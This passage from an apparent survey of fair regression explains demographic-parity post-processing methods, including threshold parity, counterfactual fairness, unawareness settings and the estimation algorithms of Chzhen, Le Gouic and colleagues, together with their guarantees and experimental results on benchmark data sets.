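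A penalty on unfairness can replace the cap. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) compares two penalties for two groups. A penalty on the squared $W_2$ distance gives the $\alpha$ formula again. The other penalty is on total variation, the share of one group's predictions without an equal counterpart in the other group. It equalizes predictions for pairs of people whose predictions are already close and leaves the others unchanged. In the three-person example, a total variation penalty with a weight of 20 changes A's predictions to 31, 40 and 50 and B's to 31, 50 and 64. Two thirds of each group now have an exact counterpart, and the mean squared error rises by only a third of a unit. But the predictions of 40 in A and 64 in B, which have no counterpart, are unchanged. This penalty therefore suits someone who wants to count how many people receive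 equal treatment better than someone worried about large gaps.

### Parity only above a threshold

Sometimes only high predictions have consequences. A hospital may monitor only the patients with the highest predicted risk, and a housing office may help only the applicants at the top of its list. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, therefore require the groups' distributions to agree only above a threshold $c$, with the same share $p$ of each group at or below it. Someone at rank $u$ in group $s$ then receives

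$$\min\{c,\, F_s^{-1}(u)\} \ \text{ if } u \le p, \qquad \max\Big\{c,\, \sum_t \pi_t F_t^{-1}(u)\Big\} \ \text{ if } u > p.$$

People in the upper part get the barycenter's value, or $c$ if $c$ is higher. People in the lower part keep their original prediction unless it exceeds $c$.

In the normal example with $c = 44.5$ and $p = 84\%$ (the barycenter's share below 44.5), the cost falls from 21.75 to about 8.2, but the rule has side effects. About 13% of group B had predictions above 44.5 but ranks below 84%, and the rule moves all of them to exactly 44.5. In group A, a person just below the 84% rank keeps a prediction of about 34, while a person just above it jumps to 44.5. These two people may be almost identical, and exact parity would have given them almost the same prediction.

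The choice of $c$ and $p$ also determines whether a best predictor exists. If $c$ is higher than the barycenter's value at rank $p$, the formula places some people exactly at $c$ when they should be above it. Le Nhat and colleagues proved that the problem then has no minimum. Raising those people slightly above $c$ satisfies the condition, and the loss can get arbitrarily close to its lower limit without reaching it.

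### Differences that may be legitimate

Demographic parity removes even differences that some people consider fair, such as those in the college admissions example. One remedy is to apply Theorem 6 separately among people who share a characteristic that may legitimately affect the prediction.

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, but three quarters of A and one quarter of B work part-time. The average predicted salaries are 20 for A and 24 for B among part-time workers, and 40 and 44 among full-time workers, with distributions of the same shape within each category. If the barycenter is taken separately within each category, its average is 21 for part-time workers, three quarters of whom belong to A, and 43 for full-time workers. The gap between the groups' overall averages shrinks from 14 to 11. The remaining gap comes entirely from the difference in working hours, whose fairness has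 to be judged separately. The mean squared error increases by 3, whereas full parity would increase it by at least 49.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses barycenters within levels of a variable for a different purpose. Its running example is a model that predicts students' grades. A student's intrinsic ability $V$ and group $S$ both influence coursework, which in turn influences the grade. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing a student's group, while keeping ability fixed, would leave the distribution of predictions unchanged. To check this, one infers $V$ from the student's record, changes the group, and draws new coursework from students with that ability in the new group. The new draw depends only on $V$ and the new group. Counterfactual fairness therefore amounts to demographic parity at each level of $V$, and the best predictor averages the groups'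 predictions at a student's rank among group members of equal ability:

$$g^*(x,s) = \sum_t \pi_t F_{t\mid v}^{-1}\big(F_{s\mid v}(\eta_s(x))\big).$$

This condition is stricter than ordinary parity. The model assumes that ability has the same distribution in every group, so equal distributions at each level of ability imply equal distributions overall. The working-hours example permits a gap because hours are distributed differently across the groups.

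A synthetic example from the same paper shows why ordinary parity can be insufficient. Ability $V$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the two groups are equally large. The outcome is roughly $V$ plus noise in the first group and roughly $-V$ plus noise in the second, so the highest predictions within each group belong to the most able members of the first and the least able members of the second. Ordinary parity gives these people the same prediction because they have the same rank in their groups, and it raises the mean squared error by about 1/4. Parity at each level of ability gives the same prediction to equally able people in both groups and raises the error by about 1/3.

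The $\alpha$ formula carries over to this setting, with $g^*$ replaced by the counterfactually fair predictor. But the approach depends on a causal model in which ability can be recovered from the features and the group, and the theory assumes that the rule for recovering it is known. If the inferred ability still reflects discrimination, the predictions can remain biased even though their distributions agree across groups at each ability level.

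### Predicting without the sensitive attribute

The formula for $g^*$ takes a person's group as an input, but a law may forbid using the group, or a lender may not have recorded it. Generali Lince and colleagues show that guessing the group from the features and then applying the formula generally fails to achieve parity. Wrong guesses lead to the wrong adjustment, so the groups' distributions still differ.

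Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, derived the best predictor for two groups when only $X$ is available. The starting point is now $\eta(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$. The solution also uses

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{P(S=A \mid X=x)}{\pi_A} - \frac{P(S=B \mid X=x)}{\pi_B},$$

which is positive if the features $x$ are more common in group A than in group B, and negative if they are less common. Features that are equally common in both groups contribute equally to both distributions, whatever the predictor does with them. Parity therefore only requires that the surplus of A, where $\Delta$ is positive, and the surplus of B, where $\Delta$ is negative, have the same distribution of predictions.

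This is again a barycenter problem, but the transport cost of changing a prediction from $h$ to $y$ is $(h-y)^2/|\Delta|$. The cost is divided by $|\Delta|$ because, when some features are only slightly more common in A, shifting a given amount of surplus means changing many people's predictions. The solution therefore changes predictions most for people whose features are most informative about their group, and doesn't change them for people with $\Delta = 0$.

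Suppose the groups are equally large. One person has a prediction of 30 and features that indicate group A with probability 0.95, so that $\Delta = 1.8$. The best pairing matches this person with someone whose prediction is 40 and whose features indicate group B with probability 0.8, so that $\Delta = -1.2$. By the formula in Generali Lince and colleagues, both receive

$$\frac{1.2 \times 30 + 1.8 \times 40}{1.2 + 1.8} = 36.$$

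A third person with a prediction of 33 and $\Delta = 0$ keeps that prediction. If the first and third people both belong to A, their order has reversed, which never happens with $g^*$. Finding the best pairs also requires numerical optimisation, because each person now has two relevant numbers, $\eta$ and $\Delta$, which do not define a rank.

When the features reveal the group exactly, the solution becomes $g^*$ again. A noisy record of the group can serve as one more feature, which gives a result between the two cases. Generali Lince and colleagues also extended the method to partial parity. All of these versions still depend on the sensitive attribute, because estimating $\Delta$ requires data that include $S$ and the predictor relies on an inference about each person's group. Whether a ban on using $S$ also covers that inference is a legal question.

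The error that parity adds is measured from a different baseline depending on whether the predictor can use $S$. Suppose $X$ is independent of $S$, the groups are equally large, and members of A earn 10 less than members of B with the same features. With access to $S$, parity raises the mean squared error by 25. Without $S$, parity adds no error because the best predictor already assigns both groups the midpoint of their earnings at each value of $X$. That predictor's error is already 25 higher than the error of the best predictor with $S$, and the final predictions under parity are the same in both cases.

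Parity can also increase the mean squared error more when the predictor can't use $S$, even from the same baseline. Suppose part-time workers earn 30 and full-time workers earn 50 in both groups, and 60% of A and 40% of B work part-time. A predictor that uses only working hours can achieve parity only by treating part-time and full-time workers alike. Its lowest possible error is then 100, which it reaches by predicting 40 for everyone. A predictor that also uses the group, and may break ties at random, can achieve parity with an error of 20.

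## Estimating the fair predictor from data

The formula for $g^*$ uses the Bayes regressor, the group prediction distributions and the population shares, all of which a company has to estimate in practice. Le Gouic and colleagues outlined a method and proved that its outputs have the right distribution in the limit of unlimited data. Other researchers worked out how fast the errors shrink and ran experiments.

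### The paper's algorithm

Le Gouic and colleagues start with $n$ people whose outcomes the company has recorded, and $m$ more people who need a prediction. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a regression model $\hat\eta_s$ to the $n$ people with outcomes, by any standard method.
2. Apply the model to all $n+m$ people and collect the predictions by group.
3. Estimate each group's share, then match predictions across groups so that the matched values are as close as possible to their weighted mean.
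4. Give each person the weighted mean of the values matched to their own prediction. If there are several possible matches, draw one at random.

When the predictions are single numbers, the third step only requires sorting, because the best match pairs people of equal rank in their groups. If the groups differ in size, one person's share of the ranks can overlap with the shares of several people in the other group, and the fourth step then picks one of them at random.

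By Theorem 8, the distribution of the algorithm's outputs converges in $W_2$ to that of $g^*$ as $n$ grows, if the fitted models meet three conditions. They must be bounded, their mean squared distance from the Bayes regressor must go to zero, and the rate at which their predictions change with the features must stay below a fixed limit. Random forests violate the last condition because their predictions jump, but many of the experiments described below use them.

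The theorem covers only the distribution of predictions, not who receives which one. If the algorithm swapped the predictions of the best-paid and worst-paid members of group A, the distribution would be the same. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so a company cannot use it to tell whether 1,000 people are enough. Le Gouic and colleagues list the rate as an open question.

The algorithm makes predictions only for people already in the sample, which is a practical drawback. A new applicant would require a new matching, which could change everyone else's prediction. The paper also mentions a simpler estimator that avoids this problem by inserting estimates into the quantile formula for $g^*$.

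### Looking up ranks for new people

Chzhen and colleagues developed the quantile formula into a complete method. They train a model on people with recorded outcomes, then apply it to a separate set of people from each group, whose outcomes they do not need. To break ties, they add a tiny random number, for example between $-0.00001$ and $0.00001$, to each prediction. They then split each group's predictions in half, using one half to find a new person's rank and the other to look up the values at that rank.

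Suppose the half of group A's data used to find ranks contains the predictions 28, 33, 41 and 50. A new member of A with a prediction of 43 is above three of these, so the estimated rank is 3/4. The halves used to look up values contain 29, 35, 42 and 51 for A, and 34, 46, 55 and 68 for B. The values at rank 3/4 are 42 and 55, so if the groups are equally large, the new person receives their average, 48.5. The lists need to be sorted only once, and each new prediction then takes a quick search.

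This method comes with a fairness guarantee for any model, however poor, and any distribution of the data. Once the noise has broken all ties, a new person is equally likely to land in any position among the others from the same group. The guarantee uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (KS), the largest gap between two groups' distribution functions. In the lending example, KS is the largest difference in acceptance rates that any cutoff could produce. If the smaller group has $N$ people without outcomes, the expected KS is at most

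$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{N+1}}.$$

The bound is 0.30 for $N = 399$ and 0.10 for $N = 3{,}599$. Lowering it to 0.01 takes almost 360,000 people. For $N \le 35$ the bound is uninformative, since KS never exceeds 1.

A second bound is much smaller, but it applies only after we average each group's distribution function over all the data sets the company might have drawn. The gap between the averaged functions is at most $2/(N+2)$, or about 0.005 for $N = 399$, and it is zero when the groups' samples are equally large. This averaging lets a data set that favours A cancel one that favours B, but a company has only one data set. Chzhen and Schreuder later removed the remaining gap by also drawing a random rank within the person's position, though their exact parity still holds only on average over data sets.

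### How accurate the estimate can be

Fairness alone is easy to achieve, since a constant prediction is perfectly fair. Chzhen and colleagues therefore also bounded the average absolute distance between their estimate and $g^*$. Up to a constant factor, this distance is at most the largest of the errors in the trained model, the estimated group distributions, and the estimated group shares. The last two errors shrink at a rate of one over the square root of the sample size.

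This bound needs stronger assumptions. At almost every combination of features and group, the trained model must be very unlikely to make large errors. The density of each group's predictions must also stay between two positive constants, which Chzhen and colleagues concede is a strong requirement. Normal distributions violate it because their density approaches zero in the tails.

The example with normal salaries shows why the fair prediction is harder to estimate in the tails. Suppose the company estimates ranks in group A from 1,000 predictions. A typical error in the estimated rank changes the fair prediction by about 280 euros for someone at the median and by about 610 euros for someone two standard deviations above the mean. The estimated rank is more precise in the tails, but neighbouring ranks there are much further apart in salary.

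More data cannot remove the cost of fairness itself. Chzhen and Schreuder showed this with a minimax bound, which concerns the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve over a class of problems. For any method that satisfies exact parity with high probability, the excess risk over the Bayes regressor can't be guaranteed to fall below the larger of two quantities:

$$\max\{\delta_n,\; C\},$$

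where $\delta_n$ is the error of ordinary regression with $n$ observations and $C$ is the cost of fairness. In the salary example, $\delta_n$ shrinks with more data, but 21.75 remains. For partial parity, $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2 C$ takes the place of $C$.

They also studied a linear model in which the groups differ only by a constant, and found a method that matches the bound up to a constant factor. Because the company must also estimate the unfairness, the method has to aim for less unfairness than the limit allows. In simulations with ten features and five groups, a version that aimed exactly at the limit exceeded it in almost half the runs. The version that aimed lower stayed below the limit on average but had a higher error.

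One might still suspect that training a fair model directly would beat correcting an ordinary one afterwards. Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, gave conditions under which it can't, apart from a constant factor. Fukuchi measures the squared distance from $g^*$, so the cost of fairness drops out. Up to constants and logarithms, the best worst-case error of a fair method then satisfies

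$$\text{regression error} \;\le\; \text{fair error} \;\le\; \text{regression error} + n^{-2\gamma/(2\gamma+1)}.$$

The last term is the error in estimating the maps that take each group's predictions to the barycenter, and $\gamma$ measures how smooth these maps are. If ordinary regression is the harder problem, its error dominates, and a company can use the best available regression method and then correct the method's predictions.

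This is usual when there are many features. With $\gamma = 1$, the error in the maps shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$, while the squared error in estimating a regression function of ten features with the same smoothness shrinks like $n^{-1/6}$. Ten times as much data then reduces the error in the maps by 78% but the regression error by only 32%.

Fukuchi replaces the bounds on the density with a weaker condition, but requires the slopes of the maps to stay between two positive constants. Fukuchi also assumes that the analyst has no prior knowledge of how the groups differ. A method that used such knowledge, for instance that the groups differ only by a constant, might do better. Parity is guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited data, and Fukuchi notes that the method's optimisation may be hard to compute.

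Fukuchi's rate is for squared error and the $n^{-1/2}$ rate of Chzhen and colleagues is for absolute error, so the exponents are not directly comparable, although Fukuchi writes that the result allows faster rates than theirs. Wang and colleagues, who also assume bounded densities, found that the squared error from estimating the group distributions shrinks like $1/n$, which is faster than $n^{-2/3}$.

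### Tests on real and simulated data

In 2020, Chzhen and colleagues tested their method on five data sets. They trained on 70% of each data set, tested on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The crime data cover 1,994 US communities, divided into two groups by their share of Black residents, and the task is to predict the rate of violent crime on a scale from 0 to 1. The law school data cover 20,649 students, grouped as white or non-white, and the task is to predict grades. A third data set contains the final grades of 649 Portuguese school students, grouped by gender.

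The table gives the paper's results for random forests on these three data sets. The competing methods are one by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, which turns fair regression into a series of standard learning problems, and one by Raff, Sylvester and Mills, which accounts for fairness as it grows the trees.

| Method | Crime: error | Crime: KS | Law school: error | Law school: KS | Students: error | Students: KS |
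|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest alone | .020 | .45 | .046 | .11 | 3.59 | .45 |
| Corrected to the barycenter | .033 | .08 | .064 | .02 | 4.18 | .02 |
| Agarwal, Dudík and Wu | .029 | .13 | .050 | .04 | 3.87 | .07 |
| Raff, Sylvester and Mills | .030 | .21 | .058 | .06 | 4.28 | .09 |

The correction raised the mean squared error by 65% on the crime data and by 39% on the law school data. It had the lowest KS on all five data sets, both with random forests and with two other kinds of model. Most of the other methods were more accurate but less fair, though on the student data the correction was both more accurate and fairer than the method of Raff, Sylvester and Mills.

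Theorem 6 compares $g^*$ only with exactly fair predictors, so the higher error does not contradict it. In the crime data, the two groups are almost equally large and have average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13. This difference alone means that exact fairness must raise the error by at least roughly $0.25 \times 0.22^2 \approx .012$, close to the observed increase of .013. If the forest is close to the Bayes regressor, no exactly fair predictor can have an error much below .032. The competing method's error of .029 would then be possible only because it did not fully remove the difference between the groups' predictions.

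Chzhen and colleagues report that, compared with the method of Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, accuracy fell by about 12% on average while fairness improved by about 53%. These percentages measure different things, and even a fall in KS from .02 to .01 counts as a 50% improvement. A better test would compare the methods' errors at the same KS, for instance by using the $\alpha$ formula to relax the barycenter correction.

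The smallest KS values should also be read with caution, because two random samples from the same distribution differ by chance. On the crime data, with about 300 test communities per group, an exactly fair predictor would have an average KS of about .07, so the reported .08 is close to the best possible. On the student data, with only about 195 test students, an exactly fair predictor would average around .12 if the correction had not used those students. The reported .02 is far lower, so it is probably not a good estimate of the gap among new students.

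Chzhen and Schreuder returned to the crime data to test the $\alpha$ formula. They used half the data for training, 30% for estimating the correction and 20% for testing, and repeated this 100 times. The corrected random forest had the best trade-off between error and unfairness at every level of $\alpha$, ahead of a nearest-neighbour method and their linear method. The linear method did reasonably well at moderate levels but could not reach very low unfairness, because it equalises only the groups' averages, not the shapes of their distributions.

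Wang and colleagues tested their caps on the distance between groups using two simulation designs, with 50 data sets for each. In the first design, a cap at half the original $W_2$ distance removed almost half of the gap on test data and increased error by about a quarter as much as exact parity did, in line with the theory. In the second design, where the groups differed most among high predictions, a cap on the largest gap left about 62% of the ranks unchanged in a representative run. Even with a cap of zero, some gap could remain on the test data, because the correction came from a different sample.

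Wang and colleagues also predicted incomes in California from 2018 census survey data, mainly as an illustration. They split the data only once, so we cannot tell how much the results depend on which people were in the test sample.

In all of these studies, the researchers predicted outcomes that were already on record, and nobody received a loan, a job or a place at a school because of a corrected prediction. The experiments therefore can't show whether lenders would follow the corrected predictions, how applicants would respond, or whether the disadvantaged group would end up better off.

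### What group averages hide

KS and mean squared error summarise whole groups, so they can hide large differences in how the correction affects individuals. In the example with normal salaries, the correction lowers the average prediction in group B by 2,500 euros, but it lowers the prediction by 4,500 euros for a member two standard deviations above the group's mean and raises it by 500 euros for one three standard deviations below.

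Tie-breaking can separate people who are identical in the data. Suppose the model predicts 30,000 euros for everyone between the 40th and 60th percentiles of group A. The added noise is far smaller than a cent, but it spreads these people randomly across those percentiles. With B's distribution as in the normal example and a weight of three quarters on B, their corrected predictions range from about 36,000 to 39,000 euros. This doesn't show up in KS, because parity still holds. The problem is worse for models with few distinct predictions, such as small decision trees.

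Converting a prediction to an estimated rank and back can also alter it slightly when no correction is needed. Wang and colleagues found this when the groups already satisfied the cap, so in the California study they returned the original predictions in such cases.

Chzhen and Schreuder checked two properties that hold exactly for $g^*$ but only approximately for an estimate. On the crime data, their method roughly preserved the order of predictions within each group. It also kept the average prediction, with both groups weighted equally, about the same, with a standard deviation of at most 5% over 100 repetitions. They compared the corrected predictions only with those of the trained model, which may rank people wrongly.
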